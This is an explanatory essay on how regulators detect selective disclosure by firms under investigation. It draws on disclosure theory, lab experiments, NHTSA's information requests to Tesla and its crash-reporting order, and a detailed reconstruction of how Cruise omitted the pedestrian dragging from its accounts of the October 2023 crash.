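# How regulators detect selective disclosure by firms under investigation, and what carries over to AI labs

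## What selective disclosure is and why regulators miss it

Selective disclosure is the practice of giving a regulator true but partial or curated evidence, so that the picture it forms is wrong. A carmaker under investigation might hand over the last ten seconds of a crash recording and keep back the first twenty. Every frame is genuine, and the regulator still comes away with the wrong idea of what happened. (US securities lawyers use the same phrase for a different practice, telling favoured investors important news before the rest of the market.)

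The problem arises wherever a public body judges a product largely from records that its maker holds. Road-safety agencies rely on car companies for much of their crash data, and drug regulators rely on trials that the applicant paid for. Investigators in these fields have found ways to notice when evidence is missing, though they sometimes notice years late. People have begun asking more recently whether these methods would work on AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

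### Lies, silence and lawful secrets

Lawyers distinguish sharply between misleading statements and false ones. Patrick Thompson borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans, the first for $110,000. When the bank failed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took over collecting its loans, he told the agency's loan servicer that he had borrowed $110,000. A jury convicted him of making a false statement to influence the agency. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously set aside the appeal ruling that had upheld the conviction, because the statute covers only false statements and a misleading statement can be true. The government had itself agreed that a surgeon who tells a patient "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of the patients died is making a true but misleading statement.

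Many other US statutes do forbid misleading statements, so the same partial answer can be a crime under one law and not under another. Whether an answer is false can also depend on the question. Thompson, whose balance with interest was $269,000, conceded that his words would have been false in reply to a question like "did you borrow $269,000?" The justices sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether his words were false in their actual context.

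In the securities dispute *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), Justice Sotomayor distinguished half-truths from pure omissions. As SCOTUSblog reported, she compared a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake (a pure omission) with one who tells them he had dessert (a half-truth). Selective disclosure to a regulator consists mostly of half-truths. It also includes silence in reply to an information request, which is a formal demand for documents, data or answers that the firm is legally bound to meet. Such silence counts because a gap in the reply implies that the firm has nothing more to send.

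Selective disclosure is a different offence from destroying evidence. The full record still exists, so a more precise demand can obtain it. A late report contains the whole record, and does the same damage as a partial one only if the regulator makes its decision before the report arrives. A firm may also lawfully give the regulator everything and redact its trade secrets from the public version. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith complained that the robotaxi company Cruise had redacted even the number of cameras on its cars from a published analysis of an October 2023 crash. That redaction is not evidence that a regulator lacked the figure, though it may be poor public relations.

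### The forms it takes

The crudest form of selective disclosure is a cropped record, such as a video that ends before the second impact or a log that starts after the driver-assistance system has switched off. A similar form is a summary that omits the decisive fact. For example, Cruise did not correct a public account of its 2023 crash that failed to mention the car had dragged the injured pedestrian.

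A firm can also answer a narrower question than the regulator asked. For example, a firm asked for all complaints of injury might supply only the written ones. It can do this by defining terms narrowly, and some narrow definitions are lawful. Honda told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that it had designed its reporting system to capture written claims of death or injury and written notices alleging that a possible defect was to blame. It had decided not to try to report claims it received only orally, and said the regulation allowed this.

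A firm can also leave out whole studies. Unpublished drug trials are the standard example. A company might run five trials, submit only the two that succeeded and describe both accurately. Finally, the sample that the regulator tests may differ from the product that customers buy, as with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised the official emissions test. Reading the file carefully would not expose this, because the file can be complete and every figure in it correct.

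### Why the regulator starts behind

The firm created the evidence, so it knows how many tests it ran and which ones it abandoned. It stores documents under its own labels, and an outsider who does not know a document's label may not find it. Its engineers know which of several thousand recorded signals matter. The firm also chooses what the regulator sees first, and an investigator who begins from the firm's summary will tend to ask follow-up questions about what it mentions.

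Standing reporting rules reduce regulators' disadvantage but don't remove it. US carmakers must send NHTSA "early warning" data, including claims of death and injury, to help it spot defects. An audit by the US transport department's watchdog (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2015) found that the agency's processes were not enough to ensure that these data were complete and accurate, partly because carmakers lacked detailed guidance on what to report. The rules had only 24 broad codes for classifying problems in vehicles with thousands of parts, so much depended on the judgement of the person filling in the form.

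Reporting gaps can last for years under such a system. Between July 2003 and June 2014, Honda failed to report 1,729 written claims or notices of injury or death, and nothing in the returns it filed indicated that any were missing. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, questions about Honda's compliance first came up during NHTSA's investigation of defective Takata airbags.

### The unravelling argument

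Economists have a well-known argument, called unravelling, that withholding evidence should be futile. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated it with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may not lie about the number but may say nothing. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled the same reasoning as a "persuasion game" and included a regulated firm facing its regulator among the examples.

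Suppose a carmaker has tested a braking system and counted between zero and four serious failures. The regulator considers each of the five possible counts equally likely. The carmaker can reveal the count or keep quiet, but it cannot misstate it. The penalty rises with the number of failures the regulator believes occurred.

If every firm kept quiet, the regulator would assume each had the average number of failures, which is two. A firm with no failures or one would then do better to disclose its results. Once those firms disclose, only firms with two, three or four failures are still silent, and the regulator's estimate for them rises to three. The firm with two failures now gains by disclosing. After it does, the estimate rises to 3.5, so the firm with three failures discloses as well. Only the firm with four is still silent, so the regulator can infer how many failures it had.

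All of this depends on the regulator knowing that the firm has a count to reveal. Grossman's buyers can see the box, and they know that the seller knows what is in it. Milgrom stated that his result requires a listener who can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He mentioned that the number of pieces of evidence might itself be unverifiable but did not explore that case, which is the ordinary one for an investigator. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) began a line of theory on why managers can hold back information even from a rational audience, and doubt about whether the information exists became one of its main explanations.

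In the braking example, this doubt means the regulator now thinks there is only an even chance that the firm ran the tests. A firm that ran none has nothing to send, and the regulator's best guess about its brakes is the average, two failures. Firms with zero, one or two failures still disclose, but those with three or four stay silent because the regulator can't distinguish them from firms that never tested. Out of every ten firms, five have no results, one is hiding three failures and one is hiding four. The regulator's best estimate for a silent firm is therefore (5 × 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 7, or about 2.4 failures, so even the worst firm, with four failures, is judged only slightly worse than average.

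Nobody in this example lies, and the regulator reasons correctly. It can't simply treat silence as guilt, because five of the seven silent firms have nothing to hide. It would help the regulator to know more about whether the tests took place. If it were 90 per cent sure that they had, only the firm with four failures would still gain by keeping quiet, and the estimate for a silent firm would be about 3.3. Learning that a record exists therefore helps the regulator even before anyone has read it.

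### How people respond to partial evidence

Real audiences are less sceptical than the rational regulator in the example. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple disclosure game in the laboratory. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback. Regulators have difficulty getting that feedback because they never hear about the omissions that succeed.

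Complete silence is also less common than selective disclosure when there is plenty of evidence to choose from. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) gave each sender a pool of true but noisy signals about a hidden fact and let the sender show a receiver either at most one or at most three of them. When the pool held more signals than the sender could show, only 17 of 2,070 messages were empty. Most senders showed their best signals.

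The correlation between the truth and the receiver's guess was 0.59 when the pool held just three signals and senders could show them all, and it fell to 0.15 when senders picked three from fifty. Receivers became warier as the pool grew, but their guesses were too optimistic on average in every version of the game.

The subjects were not trained investigators, so the exact figures from the laboratory will not transfer to regulators. In one respect, though, the receivers' task was easier than a regulator's, because the experimenters told them the size of the pool. The results also count against requiring senders to show three signals, since such a rule changes almost nothing when they already show three. An agency that asks a firm for "three representative test reports" should expect to receive the three best.

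### Why detection should not wait for proof of intent

When an investigator finds a gap, the firm usually offers an innocent explanation, which may be true. Honda blamed errors in data entry and computer coding. NHTSA's consent order with the company records one of them, a failure to enter the date of a claim or notice properly. Cruise's lawyers cited "internet connectivity issues" as part of the reason officials did not see everything Cruise allegedly meant to show them, a detail that Smith found odd.

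A single missing file can't rule out such explanations. To do that, an investigator needs internal messages, a witness or a pattern. Similarly, Farina and colleagues argue that identifying selection in general takes either direct evidence of the sender's intent or enough repeated observations to show a bias that chance would not produce.

Prosecutors do sometimes secure penalties for intentional concealment. Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion for intentionally concealing information on vehicle defects from NHTSA, after a criminal probe that included investigators from the DOT Office of Inspector General. NHTSA collected a far smaller sum, $70 million, from Honda, which admitted that it had failed to file required reports. That failure was a violation whatever the reason for it.

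Motive hardly matters for detection. A regulator deciding on a recall needs the missing injury claims whether a manager hid them or a clerk left a date field blank. If regulators leave the question of intent to the penalty stage, investigators can also ask for the rest of the file without accusing anyone.

### Four questions for any case

Investigators' methods vary a good deal by industry. How well a method works depends largely on the answers to four questions about the evidence.

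1. Does another copy of the evidence exist? A police force, a supplier or a second agency may hold a version from which the firm has removed nothing.
2. Can the regulator produce its own evidence? An agency that buys a car from a dealer and tests it on the road does not need the firm's files.
3. Is there a list of what should exist? With an independent list, the regulator can run a completeness check, comparing what the firm submitted with what ought to be there. A trial registry, a public list in which researchers enter clinical trials before they know the results, can reveal that a study is missing even to someone with no idea what it found.
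4. Is the omission itself a breach? Where the law obliges a firm to hand over everything of a certain kind, the gap is enough. Where it forbids only false statements, the regulator may end up where Thompson's prosecutors did, holding a misleading answer and still having to prove it untrue.

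## Writing the request so that an omission is a breach

Whether an omission breaks the law depends partly on the statute and partly on how the regulator words its request. Suppose an agency asks a carmaker for "information about crashes" involving its driver-assistance system. The firm knows of thirty crashes and sends files on twenty, which is arguably what the agency asked for. If the agency had asked for a list of every such crash the firm knew about on 1 March, the same reply would be incomplete, and the agency could prove it by identifying one crash that the firm knew about and left out.

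### The parts of a strong request

An agency should first send a preservation order, an instruction to stop deleting relevant records, including those the firm's systems erase automatically. It can write one before it knows much about the case. Otherwise, a log might be deleted on schedule while the lawyers are still arguing about what the request covers.

The regulator needs to define each important term in the request, because a firm can disclose less by reading a term narrowly, as Honda did with injury claims. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla about late crash reports, NHTSA defined "document" to include drafts, diaries and backup tapes. Any copy with a deletion or an added note counted as a separate document, so a firm that cut a sentence from a crash summary would have to hand over both versions.

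The agency should demand original recordings, since nobody can tell from a trimmed video what came before it. The agency should also demand an index of everything the firm holds on the subject, including items the firm is not sending, so that the investigator can ask for a missing item by name.

A firm that hands over only documents commits itself to very little, so a strong request also requires a written account of what happened, who learned of it and when, and what the firm did next. The firm must then either include the awkward event or leave a gap that the dates may reveal.

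A firm may lawfully withhold some documents, such as advice from its lawyers, but it should have to list them in a log so that investigators know they exist and can challenge the decision to withhold them. NHTSA required Tesla to give the date, subject, author and recipients of each withheld document, and the legal ground for withholding it.

The request can also require a named officer to certify, under penalty, that the answer is complete. If the answer is incomplete, the certificate is a false statement, and the agency no longer has to argue about whether a half-truth counts as one. But an officer may swear only to what he or she knows, and the firm can choose an officer who knows little. Requiring the officer to describe where the firm searched helps with this.

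Finally, the request should include a duty to correct, so that the firm must amend an earlier submission once it learns that it was wrong or incomplete. For example, a document in NHTSA's file on another Tesla inquiry compares two runs of the same search. The first, in March 2025, found 76 consumer complaints and 36 field reports, and the second, in November, found 61 and 10. The drop may have an innocent explanation, such as a better filter, but an agency can't ask about it without seeing both sets of figures. In the letter about late reports, NHTSA required Tesla to state the source of each answer and the date it last gathered the information.

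### The Standing General Order

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, is a continuing request for crash reports. It binds only the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. Some make vehicles or equipment with automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, or operate such vehicles. Others make "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver must stay attentive. Cruise filed its incomplete reports on the 2023 crash under an earlier version of the order.

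The current version is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. It applies to crashes on US public roads in which the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended.

| What happened | Systems covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Both | Five calendar days after notice |
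| A vehicle needed towing | Automated driving only | Five calendar days after notice |
| Lesser crash with damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | Automated driving only | 15th of the following month |
| Materially new information about a crash in a five-day report | Both | 15th of the following month |

The definition of "engaged" includes a failed attempt to switch the system on, and the 30-second window means a company must report a crash even if the system handed back control just before impact. "Notice" means information from any source and in any form, including spoken complaints, lawsuits and news reports, whether or not the company has verified it. This definition would not allow Honda's decision to leave out oral claims.

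The duty to correct is weaker. Companies must file updates for new information in nine fields of the form, such as whether the system was engaged, but only for crashes in the five-day category. A company that finds a plain error "should", rather than "must", contact NHTSA as soon as possible.

The deadlines were once tighter. *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), by the law firm Buchalter, describes the 2021 rule as requiring a report within one day and an update after ten. NHTSA then added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023), and in 2025 it abolished the one-day deadline.

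Two other changes in 2025 probably matter more for catching omissions. Companies used to file a monthly report even when they had no crashes to declare, so a company hiding its only crash that month had to make a false statement. Now it can file nothing, and NHTSA can't distinguish it from a company with no crashes. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have materially different information, which removes a lot of duplication but also second accounts that might have contradicted the first.

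NHTSA's reason was the reporting burden, which it put at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous approval, in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice published in May. After receiving fourteen comments, it decided to keep the order as it was. Some commenters wanted independent verification of the reports. NHTSA said that this would delay the reports, and that it already checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for unreported incidents.

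The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, but as of May 2026 it had not proposed one. The existing order runs for three years from April 2025.

A paperwork problem may have weakened the order in the meantime. Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information, and nobody has to answer a collection without a valid approval number. The order's approval dated from March 2023 and lasted three years. In March 2026 NHTSA sought to extend a "currently approved" collection, but by May it was requesting the "reinstatement" of a previously approved one. If the approval lapsed in between, a company that missed a report during the gap might argue that it had no duty to file.

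### Tesla's late crash reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened audit query AQ25002 to review whether Tesla had complied with its legal obligations. Staff had noticed that Tesla was reporting crashes several months or more after they happened. Many of the reports had arrived in a single batch and others a few at a time. According to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the fault.

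The deadline runs from the day the company has notice of a crash, not the day of the crash, so a late report does not by itself prove a breach. If a car's data never reached Tesla, Tesla may not have known about the crash. But notice can also come from a customer or a lawyer's letter, so a data fault excuses the delay only for crashes Tesla had not heard about another way. Most of the seven questions in NHTSA's letter of 10 October 2025 would help to test which delays the fault excuses.

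For each of 123 late reports, Question 1 asked for the date of first notice, the reason for the delay and the supporting documents. NHTSA also asked about the sources Tesla had entered on the forms, which included "Employee Verbal Notification", "Data Privacy Request" and "NTSB" (the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency). If an employee mentioned a crash in March and Tesla reported it in August, a broken data feed would do little to explain the delay. The NTSB may also have its own record of when it contacted Tesla.

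For this question, NHTSA oddly gave "notice" the meaning it has in the older early-warning rules, although it had deliberately defined the word more broadly in the Standing General Order. Read literally, the question lets Tesla give a later date than the one from which its reporting deadline ran. NHTSA partly made up for this by asking when an employee first learned of each crash that Tesla had attributed to an "Internal Data Process Review".

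In question 2, NHTSA asked how Tesla had identified reportable crashes since August 2021, including the date of every change to that process and the name of whoever checks that reports are complete. The answer would show whether anyone was checking. Question 3 asked how Tesla learns that its reporting systems have failed and which offices must respond. If a fault lasted for months, either Tesla had no alert for it or nobody acted on the alert, and ignoring an alert would be much worse for Tesla.

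Question 4 is the best test of the excuse. NHTSA asked for a table of every outage since August 2021 that might have affected reporting, with start and end dates, causes and the reports affected. Investigators can compare this table with the 123 crashes. Any late report that doesn't match an outage needs another explanation.

Preliminary information had also pointed to communication problems with modules in the cars. In question 5, NHTSA asked which parts were involved, who had assessed them and when. An early assessment would show that Tesla knew its crash data was incomplete well before it told the agency. In question 6, NHTSA asked for every change to the software that searches Tesla's data for reportable crashes, with the date and reason for each. This would show if someone had narrowed the search filter, whether by mistake or on purpose.

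In question 7, NHTSA asked about crashes that Tesla might not have reported. It asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data does not corroborate. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that NHTSA had found in a newspaper article about four deaths, which Tesla blamed on a drunk driver. Tesla had to confirm that it had finished reviewing its older data or say what remained. It also had to identify any data source for which its reporting might be incomplete "for any reason". If Tesla answered "none" and an unreported crash later turned up in its files, NHTSA could cite a false answer as well as a missing report.

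An earlier version of *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, dated 25 September, was tougher in two respects. NHTSA said it had received allegations of unreported crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, and it asked Tesla to list every reportable crash since August 2021 that had come from a consumer claim and that Tesla had not reported. It also barred redactions within relevant documents "in the normal course". NHTSA dropped both provisions from the October letter, which does not explain why. The September question was clumsily drafted, since it asked whether Tesla had reported each crash on a list of unreported ones, but it did require Tesla to identify the missing crashes. The October letter mostly asked how Tesla looks for them.

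In the October letter, NHTSA also did not order Tesla to preserve records, or ask for an index of everything it held or a sworn certificate of completeness. NHTSA did threaten fines for an incomplete answer, so an omission would still be a breach, but it would be hard to find.

Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November 2025, the day it was due. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret permanently, arguing that they revealed how its vehicles transmit data and how it investigates incidents. This covering letter appears to be the latest document in the public file. More than a year later, NHTSA has published no finding, and outsiders can't judge whether the data fault accounts for all 123 reports.

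### Secret from the public or from the regulator

The Cybercab inquiry raises the same problem more starkly. The Cybercab is Tesla's driverless taxi, which has no steering wheel, pedals or conventional mirrors. US carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. On 3 September 2026, the day commercial service began in Austin, NHTSA opened an audit query into how Tesla had certified the car (AQ26002, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (Axios, 2026) reports Tesla's position that the car already complies and needs no exemption. An exemption would limit how many Cybercabs Tesla could make.

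A week later NHTSA sent a Special Order with 21 requests. Like the letter about late crash reports, it was binding and carried the same maximum penalty, so Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, slightly overstated the contrast by presenting it as an escalation from a mere request to a legal demand. The more important difference is that Tesla had to answer the Special Order under oath. One request was for a list of the standards that Tesla considers inapplicable to a car with no driver, and another concerned a rule that a foot control must operate the brakes.

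Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. It replied, but Rivers (2026) found in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version was one sentence declaring the entire file confidential business information.

A company that claims confidentiality must still give NHTSA an unredacted copy, so the blank page is not evidence that Tesla withheld anything from the agency. During another Tesla inquiry, the agency wrote a *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) for its file, recording that it had received the company's answer and that no public version existed because the confidentiality claim covered all of it. A reader can't tell from the blank page whether Tesla's answer was full and candid or poor.

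Tesla has a reasonable case for some secrecy. Engineering data can help competitors, and vehicle identification numbers can reveal who owns a car. Companies may also write more freely to a regulator if they don't expect their answers to be published. The law gives some protection to commercial information that a firm keeps private and hands over under an assurance of privacy.

It is harder to see why every line should qualify as confidential business information. The safety standards are public, and a legal argument that a particular standard doesn't apply to a driverless car is not obviously a trade secret. Secrecy also makes omissions harder to detect. Former employees, crash victims and rival engineers might recognise an omission that NHTSA's staff would miss, but only if they can read the document. NHTSA also can't share confidential business information with state governments, some of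 which may hold records of their own.

NHTSA avoided much of this trouble by deciding in advance, in the Standing General Order, what companies may claim is confidential. They may make that claim for only three fields of the crash report: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA publishes everything else except personal details. Allowing the claim for the narrative is unfortunate because that is where a company explains what happened, though outsiders can sometimes match a redacted report to a known crash.

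### How requests go wrong

A mostly broad request can still be too narrow in places. In a footnote to question 5 of the Tesla letter, NHTSA excluded cases in which crash damage might have disabled a car's communications. That makes sense if the aim is to find faulty parts. But a regulator particularly wants to know about crashes that violent, and a company that relies on data from its cars is likely to miss them. The question about uncorroborated complaints covers some of these crashes, if somebody complained.

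A request can also be too broad, which delays the answers. In December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla an information request that Reuters called sweeping in *Tesla gets 5-week extension in US probe of Full Self-Driving traffic violations* (2026). The agency was investigating cars that had allegedly run red lights or entered opposing lanes while using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance package. Answers were due on 19 January. Tesla said it had to review thousands of records by hand, and NHTSA moved the deadline for key responses to 23 February. In March NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to answer one of the questions, twelve weeks after the original date, and recorded an agreement to limit that answer to Full Self-Driving. The agency might have saved some of those weeks by starting with the narrower question. But it could not easily have known in advance which records mattered,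 and cars with the alleged fault stayed on the road either way.

A firm can also answer a broad request by sending too much. If it puts a damaging email among 200,000 irrelevant pages, it has disclosed the email, but the investigator may never find it. NHTSA guards against this by making firms group documents by the question they answer and explain any that are unclear on their own. But in the Tesla letter, NHTSA also made the problem more likely by asking for every document that "relates to" the answers on 123 crashes and counting each altered copy as a separate document. An agency with few staff might do better to ask first for the index and a table of crashes, and then demand complete files on the crashes it picks itself.

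## Comparing what the firm told different agencies

A well-drafted request makes an omission a breach, but someone still has to notice the omission. One easy way is to check what the firm told other agencies. After a serious accident, a company usually talks to several public bodies within hours, often through different employees, and a fact missing from one account may appear in another. California officials learned this way that Cruise had left out the worst part of its October 2023 crash, although nobody had planned to compare accounts.

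### The crash and what Cruise knew by morning

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman who was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

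Most of what outsiders know about the following day comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state utilities commission. As Smith pointed out, Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Its lawyers interviewed no regulators, but they collected more than 205,000 documents, and the internal messages they quote are often more damaging than their conclusions.

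Cruise learned early that its car had dragged a woman. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. At 3:45 a.m. the director of systems integrity, an engineer, wrote in the company's emergency chat channel that the car had driven on after stopping. When a colleague asked whether the woman was underneath at the time, he said he believed so. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6 a.m. crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

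By then Cruise also had what its staff called the full video, 45 seconds of footage from nine cameras, which showed the dragging. Within minutes of the crash, the taxi had transmitted a 14-second clip that showed the collision but not the dragging. Staff had used that clip to make a slowed-down version for reporters and two shorter clips, of 12 and 4 seconds, that ended before the taxi hit the woman.

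### Six audiences in one day

NHTSA had asked for a briefing that covered the car's movements "following impact" and whether its systems could tell that someone was trapped. In a preparation meeting, a Cruise deputy general counsel called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team drafted an answer in case NHTSA raised it, and planned to play the full video and wait for questions. During the briefing, which began at 10:30 a.m., the engineer's home internet connection kept failing. At least once he paused the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

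A Cruise lawyer who attended told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it received the full version. Cruise uploaded the full video to NHTSA at 1:40 p.m. Less than an hour later, it filed the written report that the Standing General Order required. The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's narrative left out the dragging. A paralegal who said he had not known about the dragging drafted the narrative, and the deputy general counsel, who had known, approved it.

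The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, got its first account in an 8:28 a.m. email from a Cruise senior vice-president to the department's director. The email summarized the crash but left out the dragging, according to Vice's *Cruise Exec Omitted Pedestrian Dragging In Summary of Self-Driving Car Incident*. The vice-president had missed both early meetings, though he belonged to the chat channel where the engineer had posted. At 11:30 Cruise briefed the DMV and the California Highway Patrol together. The engineer played a video, and again nobody mentioned the dragging.

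At 12:13 p.m. the deputy general counsel discussed the DMV briefing with a colleague. She wrote that her bigger concern was that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian", according to Luu's notes on the report.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether robotaxis may carry passengers, got only a telephone call, at about 12:30. Ashlyn Kong, the commission analyst who took the call, stated under penalty of perjury that Cruise's representative said the car stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance (Kong, 2023, *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*). Fortune (2024) reported that documents seen by Bloomberg News show that Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped.

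The last briefing, at 3:30 p.m., was for San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department. The video played properly, and a fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. Cruise replayed the video as many as six times. When someone asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present were watching the full video for the first time, and one compared seeing the car move again to a "jolt of lightning". Viewers evidently needed no special training to notice the movement when the video played properly.

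| Audience | First account on 3 October | What Cruise conveyed about the dragging | Full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Video call, 9:05 or 10:05 a.m. | Nothing in words; the connection was poor, though the mayor's adviser reportedly noticed the car move again | Screen-shared only |
| NHTSA | Video call, 10:30 a.m. | Nothing in words; the video cut out | Uploaded 3 October |
| DMV and Highway Patrol | Email to the DMV, 8:28 a.m.; joint briefing, 11:30 a.m. | Nothing in words; the two sides dispute what the video showed | Uploaded to the DMV 13 October |
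| Utilities commission | Telephone call, about 12:30 p.m. | Nothing | Sent 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire | Video call, 3:30 p.m. | Confirmed it when officials asked | Played in the meeting |
| Reporters | Statements throughout the day | Nothing; Cruise said the car came to "a complete stop immediately" | Never shown |

### How the DMV found out

NHTSA's staff learned of the dragging from the file Cruise had uploaded. According to Cruise employees, an NHTSA official told them so on 13 October and complained that nobody had mentioned the dragging in the briefing.

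In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the California DMV said it had learned of the second movement only through "discussion with another government agency". A DMV spokesperson told CalMatters that the other agency was NHTSA.

Neither statement gives a date for that conversation, but other documents narrow it down. On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise in writing for footage up to the point when police told the remote operator to disable the car, so by then it wanted to see what happened after the first stop. The next day, according to Kong, DMV staff told the utilities commission they were seeking a longer video than the one Cruise had shared. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

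The discovery therefore required only one uploaded file and one conversation between officials, but it was slow. NHTSA had the evidence on the afternoon after the crash, yet Cruise's driverless taxis kept running in San Francisco for another three weeks.

### What police, fire crews and the press contributed

There is little evidence that police records exposed Cruise's selective disclosure. Emergency crews arrived between 9:33 and 9:38 p.m., after the car had made its final stop. *Woman injured after being struck by SF hit-and-run driver* (Howland, Johns and Phan, 2023) reports a police statement that officers found a woman trapped under a Cruise vehicle. The fire department's statement, quoted by Good Morning America (2023), described her as "pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader of either would assume that she lay where the car had hit her.

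The fire department also failed to mention the Nissan. This made Cruise's problem worse because its leaders became preoccupied with proving that a human driver had caused the crash. According to Quinn Emanuel, they were still preoccupied with this when they briefed regulators.

The video police obtained that night was the 14-second clip, which Cruise handed over in return for permission to take the car back to its own premises instead of having it impounded. The police file therefore began with the same gap as Cruise's early accounts. Officers later drew on witness statements, video and physical evidence for a report dated 6 October, which named the Nissan's driver as the party most at fault. The DMV credited NHTSA, not the police, as its source on the dragging.

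An investigator should still request such records. Police photographs of the blood trail on the street would have shown that the car had moved, regardless of what Cruise said. Emergency services may also record where a vehicle came to rest and what its operator told them. But the investigator needs to check which parts of the file officers observed themselves and which came from the firm.

City officials contributed more by watching Cruise's video than through their own records. On 4 October Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, told a Forbes reporter that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet or more. Peskin's source is not public, though officials from three city agencies had watched the video the day before. The reporter asked Cruise to show him the video and got no answer. Forbes published Peskin's account on 6 October, apparently the first public report of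 the dragging. The DMV wrote to Cruise four days later, so the article may have prompted officials to compare what Cruise had told them, but no published document connects the article to the letter.

Within hours of the crash, one of Cruise's own engineers identified another way outsiders could learn what the car had done. At 6:56 a.m. on 3 October, the engineer warned colleagues that a bystander's video on social media showed where the car had ended up. Anyone who also had the car's footage up to the collision could compare the two using markers in the street and work out that the car had travelled about seven metres. Officials could find the bystander's video without Cruise's cooperation.

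### Did the DMV see the full video?

Cruise disputed the DMV's order from the start. A spokesperson told CalMatters that the company had shown the department the complete video multiple times. Quinn Emanuel concluded more cautiously that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video, and that connection faults had probably prevented officials from seeing all of it clearly. Cruise accepted the law firm's conclusions.

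There is good evidence for the connection faults. At noon on 3 October, just after the DMV briefing, the engineer apologised to a colleague for "the bandwidth issues", and the lawyer sent the message about the NHTSA video the same day. Both came before anyone had accused Cruise of anything. Most of the Cruise attendees Quinn Emanuel interviewed said the engineer had shown the full version.

The DMV maintained that the video it was shown ended at the first stop, and the Highway Patrol and one Cruise employee who was in the meeting agreed. The briefing agenda linked to the 12-second clip, not the full video, but a search of the engineer's computer did not establish which one he had played.

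The 12-second clip ended before the taxi hit the woman, so it doesn't match the DMV's description. On 13 October a DMV official objected that a new six-camera video was not the nine-camera one the department had seen. That objection doesn't show that Cruise had played the full video, because according to Luu, the 12- and 14-second clips also showed nine camera views. The most likely explanation is probably that the engineer played the full video and it froze after the first stop. That would fit both sides' recollections, and the same thing had happened in the NHTSA briefing an hour earlier.

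Neither side's account excuses Cruise's staff for staying silent. They had planned to show the video without explaining it, and when it failed, they did not describe what it would have shown. Quinn Emanuel called the question of which video Cruise had played "beside the point", even though a dispute about bandwidth would have helped its clients.

It is less clear whether anyone meant to deceive the agencies. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, and argued that Cruise was unlikely to have sent the full video to NHTSA while trying to hide it from the DMV. This is a reasonable argument against a company-wide plan, but a weaker one against intent by individual employees, because different people dealt with different agencies and NHTSA had asked for a copy that day while the DMV had not. Two Cruise employees also told the lawyers, partly from hearsay,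 that colleagues were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

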